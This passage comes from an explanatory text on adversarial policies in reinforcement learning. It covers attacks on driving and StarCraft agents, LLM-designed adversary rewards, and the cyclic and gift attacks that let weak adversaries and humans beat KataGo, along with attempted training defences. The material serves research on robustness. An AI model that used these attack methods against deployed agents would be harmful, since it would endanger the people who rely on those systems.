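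In driving, a victim's failure does not by itself show that it drove badly, because an opponent may accept a loss of its own to harm the victim. Gleave and colleagues kept to zero-sum games for this reason. Suppose that each of two cars on a narrow road scores 10 for arriving, 0 for not arriving and −100 for a crash. A hostile driver can park across the road, so that neither car can score more than 0. The same driver could instead brake gently and cause the victim to swerve into a ditch. Only the second attack reveals bad driving, because the victim could have reached its destination by slowing down.

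One way to tell such cases apart is to compare the victim with a *best response*, the policy that does best against that particular opponent. In the earlier notation, the victim's shortfall is

$$\max_{\pi'} J(\pi', \pi_\alpha, 0) - J(\pi_\nu, \pi_\alpha, 0)$$

The shortfall is 0 for the parked car and 110 for the swerve. For the runner in You Shall Not Pass, it is at least 85 percentage points, because the blind runner won 99% of games against the same adversary and the original runner won only 14%.

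A large shortfall does not prove that a policy is bad. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who picks hands at random does worse than the best response to an opponent who always plays scissors, yet no opponent can beat that player in the long run. A developer would also want to know whether a policy that avoids the failure does as well in ordinary traffic.

### Attacks in traffic

In *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained neutral agents, rather than the victim's designated opponents, as adversaries. In traffic, these were cars with no part in the victim's task. In StarCraft II, they were units that could not directly harm the victim's army while it fought a separate enemy.

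Such an attacker usually has no access to the victim's rewards. Peng and colleagues instead listed visible ways for the victim to fail, such as damage and delay, and gave each a weight in the adversaries' reward. They also assumed that the adversaries see only part of the scene during play and learn the outcome at the end. A neural network with a memory for earlier observations, an LSTM, therefore estimates a reward for each step. It trains to make its estimates over an episode add up to the final result:

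$$L = \left(R_{\text{final}} - \sum_{t} M(o_t)\right)^2$$

Here $M(o_t)$ is the network's estimate from the adversaries' partial observation $o_t$. The estimates give the adversaries feedback throughout an episode instead of only at its end.

Peng and colleagues tested the attack in Highway-env, a simple driving simulator, and in StarCraft II. They also tried it on victims trained with CAMP, the method described earlier that enlarges certified radii during training. The victims' success rates were:

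| Task | Without attack | Under attack |
|---|---|---|
| Highway, three victim cars | 100% | 12% |
| Intersection, one victim car | 72% | 28% |
| Intersection, victim trained with CAMP | 82% | 44% |
| StarCraft II, one soldier on each side | 100% | 4% |
| The same battle, victim trained with CAMP | 100% | 6% |
| StarCraft II, eight soldiers on each side | 95% | 8% |

The CAMP rows come from a rare direct test of a certificate-based defence against opponents who act within the rules. In the StarCraft battle, the defence made almost no difference. At the intersection, the attack lowered the success rate by 38 percentage points with CAMP and by 44 without it. Training for a larger certified radius therefore gave little protection once other agents changed their behaviour. These results do not contradict CAMP's certificates, which assume a fixed transition function.

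It is less clear why the victims failed. Three adversarial cars shared the highway with three victims and two other vehicles, so the adversaries might have confused the victims or simply blocked the road. Peng and colleagues compared results with and without the attack, but did not report controls like the random, motionless and blinded ones in the robot games, so we don't know how far the victims fell short of a best response. If the adversaries did block the road, the attack could still matter to a fleet owner, but it would reveal little about how well the policy drives.

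On one StarCraft map, retraining the victims raised their win rate under attack from 0% to 80% but lowered their win rate without an attack from 95% to 35%.

### Language models and critical moments

In *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025) used a language model to design the adversary's reward. Their method, ARCS, prompts GPT-4o to write four candidate reward functions and briefly trains an adversary with each. A second copy of the model compares the results and picks the best candidate, which guides the next set of proposals. The process ran for four rounds. The final reward for Sumo Humans gave points for standing upright, controlling the ring and unbalancing the opponent, and its emphasis shifted from stability to aggression as the adversary began to win.

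ARCS then finds *critical states*, the moments when a bad action hurts the victim most. It trains a selector to choose a limited number of steps where replacing the victim's action with a random one lowers the victim's return as much as possible. In You Shall Not Pass, the runner failed 79% of the time when random actions were forced at the selected steps, compared with 57% when the steps were chosen at random.

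In a final round of training, the adversary receives an extra reward at critical states. Two further networks predict what the victim will observe next and how it will act. The extra reward is higher when the adversary's move changes the victim's predicted observation only slightly but its action a great deal. ARCS thus favors small observation changes made through legal play, but it does not keep them within a certified radius.

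Jiang and colleagues compared ARCS with the methods of Gleave and colleagues and of Guo and colleagues, which they ran themselves. The adversaries' success rates were:

| Task | Win-or-loss reward (Gleave and colleagues) | Difference of returns (Guo and colleagues) | Language-model reward | With critical states (ARCS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sumo Humans | 37% | 51% | 60% | 65% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 51% | 74% | 80% | 85% |
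| Kick and Defend | 68% | 80% | 87% | 91% |
| Merging onto a highway | 33% | 38% | 53% | 60% |
| Leaving a highway | 28% | 41% | 51% | 55% |
| Cutting in from an on-ramp | 27% | 33% | 51% | 54% |

Most of the improvement comes from the language model's rewards, while the critical states add between 3 and 7 percentage points. The 51% for the win-or-loss reward in You Shall Not Pass is far below the 86% that Gleave and colleagues reported for their best of five adversaries. The figures can therefore be used to compare methods within this study, but they do not show that ARCS is about as strong as the original attack.

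The driving results also lack a clear baseline. In the test of critical states, victim driving agents failed in 39% to 43% of episodes even when none of their actions were replaced. If ordinary traffic caused those failures, ARCS raised the failure rate by only 13 to 17 percentage points.

ARCS also requires more access than the original attack, although Jiang and colleagues call it a black-box method because it does not use the victim's weights. The adversary sees the victim's observations during play, and the search for critical states requires a copy of the victim whose actions the attacker can replace. An attacker who could only drive near the victim on a public road would have neither the observations nor the copy.

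### Physical robots and teams

Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulators, but *Attacking Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Adversarial Minority Influence* (2023) reports what its authors believed to be the first real-world test of an adversarial policy. The researchers trained policies for ten small wheeled robots in simulation and then held them fixed. The robots, scattered around an arena, had to gather in one place while an adversary inside the group tried to prevent it.

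In ten physical trials of each method, the new attack did significantly more damage than any alternative. It was also the only one that lured another robot away from the group to join the adversary.

Peng and colleagues object that attacks from inside a team may succeed simply because the team has lost a member. In their experiments, making one team member act at random sharply raised the failure rate. The comparison with other attacks partly answers this, since those attacks also removed a cooperative member. The robot that followed the adversary is stronger evidence against the objection, because its own policy led it away from the others.

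A more recent physical test, described in *Beyond the Patch* (2026), used specially designed objects to mislead a Fetch robot as it reached for a soup can or a cube, guided by a camera on its wrist. The attack still worked when the researchers moved the designed object during the task or partly hid it. The camera recorded a real object, so its images were accurate, as an agent's observations are when a blocker lies down. But the object was not an opponent, because it had no policy and could not respond to the robot.

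Broader evidence from teams of agents also indicates that protection against one kind of disturbance need not extend to another. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 82,000 experiments in simulations of robot hands, drone swarms, traffic signals and power grids. The experiments disturbed the agents' observations, their actions or the environment. In some of the action tests, one team member spent a fifth of the time following a policy trained to do harm. Policies that coped with disturbed actions across the whole team could still fail when a single agent received altered observations.

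## How weak opponents beat superhuman Go programs

The simulated robots and cars were not especially skilled, so their failures might only reflect unfinished training. Wang and colleagues attacked KataGo because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit. KataGo plays Go far better than any person, learned by playing against itself, and looks ahead before each move. They still trained two adversaries that beat it, and a novice beat both adversaries.

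### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo's network has two main outputs, called *heads*. The *policy head* gives a probability for every possible next move, and the *value head* estimates the probability of winning. KataGo can play from the policy head without looking ahead. Wang and colleagues estimate that it still plays at the level of a weak professional when it does this.

Normally, KataGo first runs a *Monte Carlo tree search*, which builds a tree of possible continuations one position at a time. Each visit starts from the current position and follows moves down the tree until it reaches a position that is not there yet. The search adds this position, along with the network's evaluation of it. At a position $x$ where it is KataGo's turn, the search follows the move $c$ with the highest value of

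$$\bar{V}(c) + \alpha\, \pi(c)\, \frac{\sqrt{S(x) - 1}}{1 + S(c)}$$

Here $\bar{V}(c)$ is the average evaluation of the positions examined so far after move $c$, and $\pi(c)$ is the policy head's probability for that move. $S(x)$ and $S(c)$ are the numbers of positions in the tree from $x$ and from $c$ onwards, and $\alpha$ is a constant. On the opponent's turns, the search applies the same rule from the opponent's side.

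Suppose α is 1 and the tree holds 101 positions. Move A has an average evaluation of 0.55, a policy probability of 0.60 and 79 positions, so it scores 0.55 + 0.60 × 10/80 = 0.625. Move B has an average evaluation of 0.60, a policy probability of 0.05 and 9 positions, so it scores 0.60 + 0.05 × 10/10 = 0.65. The search therefore visits B next. When the search ends, KataGo favours the move it examined most. During training, the policy head learns to imitate the search's choices, and the value head learns to predict who wins each self-play game.

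Search makes KataGo much stronger, and Wang and colleagues estimated that it is superhuman above 128 visits per move. But both terms in the search formula depend on the network. If the policy head gives the only good move a tiny probability, the search rarely tries it. Lan and colleagues observed the same weakness in their own attack. If the value head also rates lost positions as won, the search does not detect the bad moves until it looks far enough ahead to reach the disaster.

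### Training against a frozen victim

The attackers could run KataGo's network on any position but did not use its weights. Their adversary's training resembled KataGo's own, with three changes.

In ordinary self-play, a program learns from the moves of both sides. Wang and colleagues instead had the adversary play against a fixed copy of KataGo, and trained the adversary only on its own turns. Training it on KataGo's moves as well would have taught it to imitate KataGo.

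The attack also uses a modified tree search. An ordinary search predicts the opponent's replies with the searcher's own network, which makes sense when a program plays itself. The modified search draws the victim's replies from KataGo's policy head instead. Suppose the adversary can threaten a large group that its own network would defend 95% of the time but that KataGo's policy head defends only 10% of the time. An ordinary search would dismiss the threat, but the modified search finds that it usually works.

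This prediction is exact only if KataGo plays without search. Wang and colleagues also built a version that runs KataGo's full search at each of the victim's turns in the tree, but the computation it needs grows with the victim's visits. For an adversary with 600 visits and a victim with 4,096, choosing one move could take about 2.5 million network evaluations. Most of the experiments therefore used the prediction without search, which underestimates a victim that searches.

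The third change was a curriculum of increasingly strong opponents. The adversary's network started from random weights and had 6 blocks of layers, compared with 40 in the strongest KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked. A random player loses every game against such a victim, but it can still learn something from a loss, because KataGo's training method also trains the network to predict details such as who will own each point at the end. Wang and colleagues therefore began with old, weak versions of KataGo and moved to a stronger one each time the adversary won more than half its games. In the longer of their two training runs, they then gave the strongest network more and more visits, up to 131,072 per move.

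### Winning by a pass

The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against the strongest KataGo network without search. It secured one corner and left stones scattered through the areas that KataGo controlled. KataGo then passed and the adversary passed too, which ended the game. Under the Tromp-Taylor rules, KataGo got no points for the empty space around the scattered stones, so the adversary's corner was enough to win.

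In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times, and won the three games in which it did not pass. After KataGo's final move, its value head always put its chance of winning above 99.5%. On average, the network predicted a win by about 135 points when KataGo was one move away from losing by 86. The adversary's value head made predictions close to the actual results, so neural networks can evaluate such positions accurately if they have trained on them.

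The attack took 20.4 GPU-days (days of computation on one V100 graphics processor), only 0.13% of the computation that went into KataGo. It was also easy to stop by having KataGo search more. When KataGo used 8 visits per move, the adversary's win rate fell to 15%, although an adversary that simulated KataGo's search exactly still won 88% of games. With 32 visits or more, the attack failed.

Lan and colleagues objected that this result depends on an unusual way of scoring, because KataGo wins these games if the dead stones are removed before scoring. Wang and colleagues answered that KataGo had trained under these rules and that they had configured it to use them. The rules are an input to the network, and this version was at least as common in training as any other. Wang and colleagues had also switched off the optional features that make KataGo pass earlier against people.

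KataGo did fail at the game it was set to play, but the objection limits what we can conclude from that. The failure was in deciding when to stop, which is weak evidence of how well KataGo fights over stones. Tony Wang, the study's first author, wrote that the team was already working on attacks with "no weird rule technicalities".

The researchers patched KataGo so that it could pass only when it had no legal moves left outside completely safe territory. The patched program was about as strong as before and beat the first adversary in all 1,600 test games.

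The patch also created a new weakness. In a *seki*, a standoff between two groups, whichever player moves there first loses stones. The right choice is often to pass, which the patch forbids. One adversary, which began from an early KataGo network instead of random weights, learned to set up such standoffs. It beat the patched program consistently but lost to the original.

### A cyclic game, move by move

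Repeating the attack against the patched program produced the *cyclic adversary*, which wins by capturing a large group. The captured stones leave the board during play, so Lan and colleagues' objection does not apply. This adversary also beats unpatched KataGo.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, goes through a typical game in *Game analysis* on the project's website. KataGo played Black with 1,600 visits per move, and the adversary played White.

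White's opening moves were poor. By move 9, KataGo estimated its chances of winning at above 90%, and Pelrine agreed that a strong human in its position would have had a large advantage. At move 20, White began to build a small square of four stones in one quarter of the board. A human player would normally consider these stones dead. Elsewhere, White mostly played close to the edges and left the centre to KataGo. The researchers suspect that this helped White later, because KataGo often leaves moves unanswered in areas where it is already strong.

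Black's stones surrounded the small White square. From move 74, White used the square to help surround those Black stones, which took more than 100 moves. Meanwhile, Black's stones joined into a loop, with White stones inside and outside it. KataGo, playing Black, had many chances to break out or connect the loop to safety.

It missed the last of them just before move 189. The game continued for another 109 moves, and White won by 83.5 points. *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's overview, notes that KataGo can keep predicting a win with high confidence for many moves after its position is lost.

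Typically, KataGo puts its chances above 99% for most of such a game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture. In some games it swings back and forth first. *Game analysis* gives these estimates from a game in which KataGo had 4,096 visits per move:

| Move | KataGo's estimate of its chances |
|---|---|
| 248 | 91% |
| 250 | Below 1% |
| 254 | Above 99% |
| 266 | Below 1% |
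| 268 | 99% |
| 272 | Below 1% |

The adversary captured the group at move 273 and won by 140.5 points. These swings came during a *ko* fight, in which the players take turns capturing a single stone at the same spot. The rules forbid repeating a position, so each player must play elsewhere before recapturing. The adversary's own estimates changed far more slowly.

### Deep search does not remove the failure

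The cyclic adversary used 600 visits per move. Its results against KataGo without the patch were:

| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With only 50 games, the true win rate in the last row could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. KataGo also had to spread its 10 million visits over 1,024 parallel threads to finish in a reasonable time, which makes each visit somewhat less useful. Even so, this is far more search than anyone would normally use, as a single move takes over an hour on a high-end home computer. The adversary won six of the eight games that *Cyclic attack* lists at this level, by margins of 89.5 to 167.5 points. The margins are large because the adversary either captures a huge group or gives up most of the board trying.

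Training this adversary took 2,223 GPU-days, about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, but the adversary played less than 2% as many games as KataGo did in training. Its games took a lot of computation because KataGo searched deeply in the later ones. An earlier version of the adversary, trained with 7.6% of KataGo's computation, already beat the patched program in 94% of games at 4,096 visits.

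More search does help KataGo. Pelrine took ten games that KataGo had lost with 1,600 visits per move and found the last position in each from which it could still have won. When the researchers gave KataGo 500,000 visits on those positions, it chose a winning move in eight of the ten.

But the adversary had adapted to deeper search. In games against KataGo with 1,600 visits, an early version of the adversary completed the capture an average of 6.4 moves after KataGo's last chance to avoid it. The final version, playing against 10 million visits, took an average of 8.4 moves, so KataGo had to search further ahead to detect the capture in time. Wang and colleagues also picked five positions from games that KataGo had lost with 1 million visits and gave it 1 billion visits to choose a single move in each. It chose a losing move in all five.

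The adversary did best when its search used between 128 and 600 visits. More visits did not help, so its wins did not come from deeper search. Its simplified prediction of KataGo sometimes contributed to its losses. In four of ten losses that Pelrine examined, the adversary could have captured the loop immediately or on its next turn but delayed, partly because it predicted that KataGo would leave the loop undefended.

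Every board in these games was legal, and KataGo's network received each one accurately, so a per-step certificate would only have preserved its losing moves. KataGo's search generated future boards using the exact rules of Go, so it could have found what its moves would really lead to. It still chose losing moves because its network guided the search and misjudged many of those boards.

### Why beating KataGo does not require playing Go well

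A stronger program could beat KataGo without revealing any particular weakness, so Wang and colleagues checked how well their adversaries played against people. Tony Wang, a novice, played each adversary twice. According to *Human games*, he beat the cyclic adversary by 36.5 and 65.5 points, and the passing adversary by more than 250 points each time.

The researchers also let the public play the cyclic adversary on the online server KGS for a month. After more than 2,300 games, it ranked around 17 kyu, a novice level. It was at some disadvantage because it used KataGo's policy head to predict its human opponents' moves. The researchers doubt that better predictions would have helped much, since the adversary often failed even against other versions of KataGo.

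The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats human professionals, and ordinary amateurs beat the adversary. As in rock-paper-scissors, the relation is *non-transitive*, meaning that A can beat B and B can beat C even if A cannot beat C.

The Elo system, which Go and chess players use, cannot represent this because it gives each player one number and predicts results from the difference. Wang and colleagues estimated that KataGo would have a rating of about 4,500 with 512 visits, when the best human had 3,845. The adversary won 97.3% of its games against KataGo at the stronger setting of 4,096 visits. That win rate corresponds to a lead of about 620 points, so the adversary should have a rating above 5,100, but it plays like a beginner against everyone except KataGo and similar programs.

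This counts against the hope that such cycles mostly disappear among highly skilled players. That hope may still hold for players who are all good at Go in general. But an attacker does not need that general skill, so a developer who tests a program only against strong players could miss a weakness like this one.

Weak play alone does not reliably beat KataGo. Wang and colleagues tried simple fixed strategies, such as playing at random, filling the board from the edges, and copying KataGo's moves in mirror image. Filling the edges won 45% of games as White against KataGo without search, mostly because of White's compensation points. None of the strategies worked well once KataGo had four visits per move, or against the patched program even without search.

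The adversary's skill was also specific to its victim. As it improved against the latest KataGo network, its win rate against a much older and weaker network fell. The researchers think the older network did not recognize the trap either, but made many unnecessary defensive moves when far ahead, some of which happened to save the group.

### Other programs and human attackers

Without further training, the cyclic adversary also won some games against two other superhuman programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. It won 8 of 132 games (6.1%) against Leela Zero, which used up to 40,000 visits per move, and 5 of 142 (3.5%) against ELF OpenGo, which used up to 80,000.

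These rates are low, but even the best human players almost never beat such programs. The adversary also still used KataGo's network to predict every reply, even though it was playing a different program. Wang reports that it won these games through the same cyclic attack. An adversary trained against Leela Zero itself might do much better.

Pelrine learned the strategy by studying the adversary's games and then used it without a computer's help, which is stronger evidence of a shared weakness. He built a small group for the program to surround, surrounded the loop of stones the program had formed, and made its capture certain before the program defended. He also had to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to win the game.

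He beat both KataGo and Leela Zero at 100,000 visits per move, and won six of nine games against Leela Zero at 4,096. On KGS, he beat the strongest bot available, a customised KataGo, in 14 of 15 games. In the remaining game he captured the loop, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win. He also won after giving the bot nine free stones at the start. With that advantage, a human professional would almost never lose to anyone.

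Other players have since repeated the attack against KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* describes it as a substantial vulnerability of KataGo and other superhuman programs. Finding the strategy took about a million games and a large amount of computing, but a person can carry it out without access to the victim's network. An attacker could therefore develop a strategy against a public program and use it on a private one.

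### Why KataGo misjudges loops

David Wu, KataGo's creator, suggested an explanation in the discussion of the LessWrong post *Go has been un-solved*. KataGo's network is *convolutional*, meaning that each layer mostly combines information from neighbouring points, so information crosses the board one step at a time. The network could count a group's liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone. A stone that receives a count of five from its eastern neighbour and touches one more empty point would pass six to the west.

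This works for a group shaped like a line or a tree, where a count can never return to its starting point, but in a loop it can. Suppose a loop of 16 stones has five liberties. A count that moves one stone per layer returns to its start after 16 layers, and a second lap adds the same five liberties. The group then appears to have ten liberties and to be in no danger.

Another participant doubted that this explanation was complete, because KataGo solves simpler problems in which a group has liberties inside it. Wu replied that those problems contain no large loop. When he edited positions to break the loop but left the inner group surrounded, the misjudgement disappeared. The pairs of boards described earlier, which differ by one stone, are also evidence that the loop triggers it.

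Miscounting liberties is unlikely to explain everything. KataGo's input marks groups with up to three liberties, so a wrong count should matter most while a group has more than three. But KataGo often predicts a win with high confidence until one move before the capture, when the group can have few liberties left. Wu was more than 70% confident in the general explanation but said some details could be wrong.

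The other part of his explanation is that training put little pressure on KataGo to learn a better method. Small loops, such as a ring of stones around a single empty point, are common and easy to recognise. Wu estimated that large loops whose safety is in doubt arise in fewer than 0.1% of ordinary games. At that rate, fewer than 57,000 of the 56.6 million games behind the attacked network would have contained one. A counting method that fails only on such loops is therefore almost always right.

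Self-play does little to make these positions more common. A copy of KataGo that built the trap would beat the other copy, but neither has learned that the trap works, so they seldom build it. The adversary built loops in game after game because its training rewarded whatever beat KataGo.

Wu also checked the network outputs of Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo on selected positions, and all three badly misjudged the loops. These programs are all convolutional and learned through similar self-play, so comparing them cannot show whether the network's design or its training is responsible. A better test is to change the design by using a *transformer*, a network that can relate distant points directly. *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024) uses the cyclic adversary to examine whether transformer layers help a Go program combine information from across the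 board. Wang's team also trained a Go program with a transformer instead of a convolutional network, and *Adversarial policies in Go* reports that it was still vulnerable to the cyclic attack. Convolution therefore cannot be the only cause, and the shortage of loops in self-play is the more likely one.

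## What training defences protect against

If self-play leaves weaknesses because some positions almost never arise, different training might remove them. One candidate is the training that produces observation-norm certificates. The certificates do not cover opponents, but one could argue that the training also makes the network smoother, so that similar observations lead to similar actions. A smoother network might behave more sensibly in unfamiliar situations, including those an opponent creates.

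### Smoother networks

The training penalty of Zhang and colleagues smooths a policy only around observations seen in training, and legal play can produce observations far from those. By the rough estimate given earlier for the humanoid robots, an observation of a blocker on the ground is 20 to 100 radii away. Even if an action's probability could change by at most 2 percentage points per radius, it could go from 0 to 100% over 50 radii.

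Smoothness could still help against some adversaries. A runner that hardly reacts to the blocker's posture resembles the blind runner, which did well against the adversary but badly against an ordinary blocker. Reacting less is therefore a good defence only when the runner does not need to respond to the blocker.

No published experiment in the robot games or Go appears to have trained adversarial policies against victims that had learned to resist small observation changes. In the closest test, described earlier, Peng and colleagues found that training victims with CAMP gave them little protection against neutral agents.

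The indirect evidence is discouraging. *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) cites results that certified adversarial training limits how well policies generalise, and earlier work that found observation changes that harm even policies trained to be robust. If such training does weaken generalisation, it could make a victim perform worse in the unfamiliar states that an opponent creates. This is an inference, not a measured loss against opponents.

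### Training against the attack itself

A more direct defence is to train the victim on the attack. *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* proposes this for altered observations, training the victim and an observation attacker alternately. The same scheme works with an opponent in place of the observation attacker.

*Position* (2025), a paper on the limits of certified robustness, describes a repeating cycle in work on image classifiers, in which each defence counters a particular attack and seldom resists others. Adversarial training countered single-step attacks such as the fast gradient sign method. Attackers then used several steps, defenders responded with defensive distillation, and attackers defeated that too. The retrained humanoid runners followed the same pattern when new adversaries learned to trip them.

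Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether Go programs could be made more robust to attack. They considered Go an unusually favourable case because the programs are far stronger than people, an opponent has only a limited set of legal moves, and robustness need not conflict with ordinary strength in a zero-sum game. The defenders also had a clear target, because people can recognise the cyclic attack and easily teach a novice to stop it.

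### KataGo's training on loops

In December 2022, KataGo's main training run began playing 0.08% of its self-play games from hand-written positions based on the cyclic adversary's strategy. KataGo plays both sides from these positions, so its network learns how such fights end. Adding more loop positions found by online players raised the share to a few tenths of a percent. Large loops in danger of capture are so rare in ordinary self-play that even this small share made them considerably more common.

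The training worked against the original attack. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, KataGo's May 2023 network beat the original cyclic adversary in 1,882 of 2,000 games without search. The undefended 2022 network had lost every such game. But Wang and colleagues then *fine-tuned* the adversary by training it further against the defended network. The new version won 47% of games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move.

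Tseng and colleagues repeated the contest with KataGo's network from December 2023, which had received more than twice as much training on these positions. They trained the adversary for another 1,098 GPU-days, starting against a KataGo network that used one visit per move and doubling the visits whenever the adversary won often enough. They also switched to newer KataGo networks as these appeared. After this training, the adversary won 65% of games against the December network at 4,096 visits and 27% at 65,536.

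This adversary nearly always built the same shape inside the loop. The researchers suspected that KataGo's training had removed many versions of the attack, leaving fewer that worked. In February 2024, David Wu added positions from the adversary's games to KataGo's training, and by May the adversary's win rate at 4,096 visits had fallen to 3%.

A third round of fine-tuning produced an adversary that made larger loops. It won 75% of games against the May 2024 network at 4,096 visits and 56% at 65,536. The additional training took 293 GPU-days, about 0.7% of the computation used to train the victim, but it started from an adversary that Wang and colleagues had already fine-tuned. The researchers stopped while the win rate was still rising because training against a victim that searched so deeply had come to require a lot of computation.

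The larger loops also worked against the older December network. At 65,536 visits, the new adversary beat it in 35% of games, compared with 27% for the adversary trained against it. The December network's weakness was therefore broader than what its first attacker exploited, and the narrow shape may have been partly due to chance in that attacker's training.

People can still carry out these attacks, but it is harder than before. Kellin Pelrine, who had beaten the undefended program, needed more than 20 attempts to copy the narrow attack against the December network at 512 visits. *Positional adversarial training*, a page on the project's website, describes how he finally succeeded. In his failed attempts, KataGo had detected the danger in time. In the game he won, one move both threatened to cut off a valuable string of stones attached to the loop and removed a liberty from the loop. KataGo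 let him capture the string and then failed to save the loop. With the larger loops, he won at 4,096 visits after only two failures.

### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues also looked for weaknesses unrelated to loops. They took an early version of the original adversary, which had not yet learned the cyclic attack, and trained it against the December 2023 network. It learned to make KataGo give away two stones and won 91% of games at 512 visits.

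The attack depends on *eyes*, which are empty points enclosed by a group. A group with two separate eyes is permanently safe, because an opponent would have to fill both at once to capture it. The adversary begins with a group that has too few eyes to survive, and KataGo has a stone beside it. The exchange then runs as follows:

1. KataGo adds a second stone next to the first, and the pair has only one liberty.
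2. The adversary plays on that liberty and captures both stones.
3. KataGo now wants to capture the adversary's new stone by playing where its own first stone stood. That would recreate the board as it was before step 1, which the *superko* rule against repeated positions forbids.
4. KataGo has to play elsewhere, and the adversary uses the time to complete its second eye.

The superko rule used in these games forbids the recapture because it compares only the stones on the board. A version that also compares whose turn it is would allow it, because it was KataGo's turn before step 1 and would be the adversary's turn after the recapture.

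In one game described in *Positional adversarial training*, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at 98% by move 24. It first offered its opponent two stones at move 206, when this was still harmless, and then repeated the offer several times. At move 344, the offer saved an opposing group that should have died. KataGo still seemed to be ahead, but it made the same mistake on the other side of the board at move 366 and lost by 10.5 points.

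The mistake is odd because KataGo's network receives both the rules in force and a plane that marks moves forbidden by superko. The gift would not have helped KataGo even without the rule. Wu found that the network's predictions in these positions did not change when he changed the superko rule, although the rule determines whether the gift is a disaster. His best guess was that the network had overgeneralised, because the choice of superko rule almost never matters and similar shapes occur in ordinary games where the moves come in a different order and the gift does no harm.

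The gift positions are a serious problem for the argument from smoothness because the network reacts too little to an input that matters. Under a certificate against changes to that input, this lack of reaction would qualify as robustness. In the loop positions described earlier, the network reacts too much to a change in one stone's colour. Making the network smoother everywhere might reduce the error in the loops, but it would not teach the network to respond to the superko rule.

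The gift attack was also easier to stop than the loops. The damage follows within two or three moves, so a modest search often finds it. Pelrine copied the attack successfully against KataGo at one visit per move but failed at 256 and 512 visits. After Wu added gift positions to the training data, the adversary won none of 200 games against the May 2024 network at 512 visits.

### Nine rounds of attack and defence

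KataGo's developer had added positions as people found them. Tseng and colleagues then automated the process to see whether enough rounds would leave no attacks to find. They began with the undefended 2022 network and the original cyclic adversary. In each of nine rounds, they trained the victim against the latest adversary until the victim's results stopped improving, froze it, and then trained the adversary to beat it.

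The victim played 18% of its training games against the adversary and the rest against itself, to preserve its general strength. Self-play games provided both sides' moves for training, but games against the adversary provided only the victim's, so they made up about 10% of the training moves. This was a far larger share than in KataGo's own training. The method also did not need a Go expert to choose positions.

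Each victim soon learned to beat the adversary it trained against, winning more than 95% of games at 256 visits, and it still beat earlier adversaries. The adversaries also continued to beat earlier victims. The two sides therefore did not cycle through the same strategies, as players can in rock-paper-scissors. The victims kept beating earlier adversaries partly because their training data always included the games from every previous round.

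But the last adversary, which no victim had trained against, won 59% of games against the final victim at 4,096 visits and 42% at 65,536. It had trained only against versions that used up to 512 visits. Like its predecessors, it captured a loop. The loops differed in size, place on the board and the shape of the group inside them. People find all these variations about equally easy to defend against, but the victims had to learn them separately.

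Wu gave a reason why there are so many such versions. A loop may or may not contain an eye, the group inside it may be alive, dead or undecided, and each group involved may have a different number of liberties, so a huge number of different fights are possible. Self-play explores similar fights between ordinary groups reasonably well, but the network does not transfer enough of that knowledge to loops.

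An outside attacker would not normally have the eight earlier adversaries, so Tseng and colleagues also trained two new ones without access to the intermediate victims:

| Adversary | Starting point | Win rate at 512 visits | Win rate at 4,096 visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Atari" | Early version of the original adversary | 81% | 4% |
| "Stall" | Finished version of the original adversary | 91% | 5% |

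Training the atari adversary took less than 5% of the computation used to train its victim, KataGo. The adversary is named after the Go term for a stone or group with one liberty left. It leaves many of its own stones in atari and threatens to split KataGo's loop at a point where two pairs of stones face each other across a gap. KataGo could save the loop by capturing some of the stones in atari, but it fills the gap instead. This removes the loop's last spare liberty, and the adversary captures the whole loop on the next move.

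The stall adversary passes for its first few moves. *Iterated adversarial training*, another page on the project's website, says the purpose of passing is not completely clear, but suggests that the delay may make the board look unfamiliar to the network. Changing one of KataGo's passing settings defeats this adversary, but the researchers expect that they would have found another adversary if they had trained with that setting.

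The defence also reduced the network's ordinary strength in this training run. The undefended 2022 network won 66% of its games against the final victim, with both at 4,096 visits, a lead of about 115 Elo points. In theory, a network can become more robust in a zero-sum game without losing ordinary strength.

### A different kind of network

The third defence in the research summary *Beyond the Board* replaced the convolutional network with a *vision transformer*, which divides the board into squares of two by two points. Tseng and colleagues trained the program with this network from scratch by self-play, but it still had the weakness.

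The program trained for 563 GPU-days, a small fraction of KataGo's training. At 32,768 visits, it played at roughly the level of the best professionals. According to *Vision transformer*, it won two of three games against professional players, using 65,536 visits. It lost one game to Ryan Li after mishandling a complicated corner opening, a known weakness of earlier Go programs. It won the rematch, in which Li agreed to avoid that opening.

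The original cyclic adversary, which had never trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of games against the transformer program at 512 visits. After fine-tuning, it won 78% at 65,536 visits. Pelrine also beat the program at that setting by capturing a loop. Tseng and colleagues do not rule out that a much deeper transformer, or some other design, would avoid the weakness.

Relative to training the victim, this attack took much more computation than the attacks on KataGo. The fine-tuning alone took about 409 GPU-days, nearly three quarters of the computation used to train the transformer. The experiment is good evidence that a transformer can have the weakness, but it provides little evidence about how much computation it would take to attack one trained for as long as KataGo.

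*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* describes a hybrid network that alternates convolutional and transformer layers. Tseng and colleagues report that it beat a convolutional network of similar size and better handled a set of cyclic positions from the existing adversary's games, though it still made mistakes on them. The defended KataGo networks did well against existing adversaries but then lost to new ones, so results on a fixed set of positions cannot establish how the hybrid would fare against an adversary trained to beat it.

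### What "robust" means without a ball

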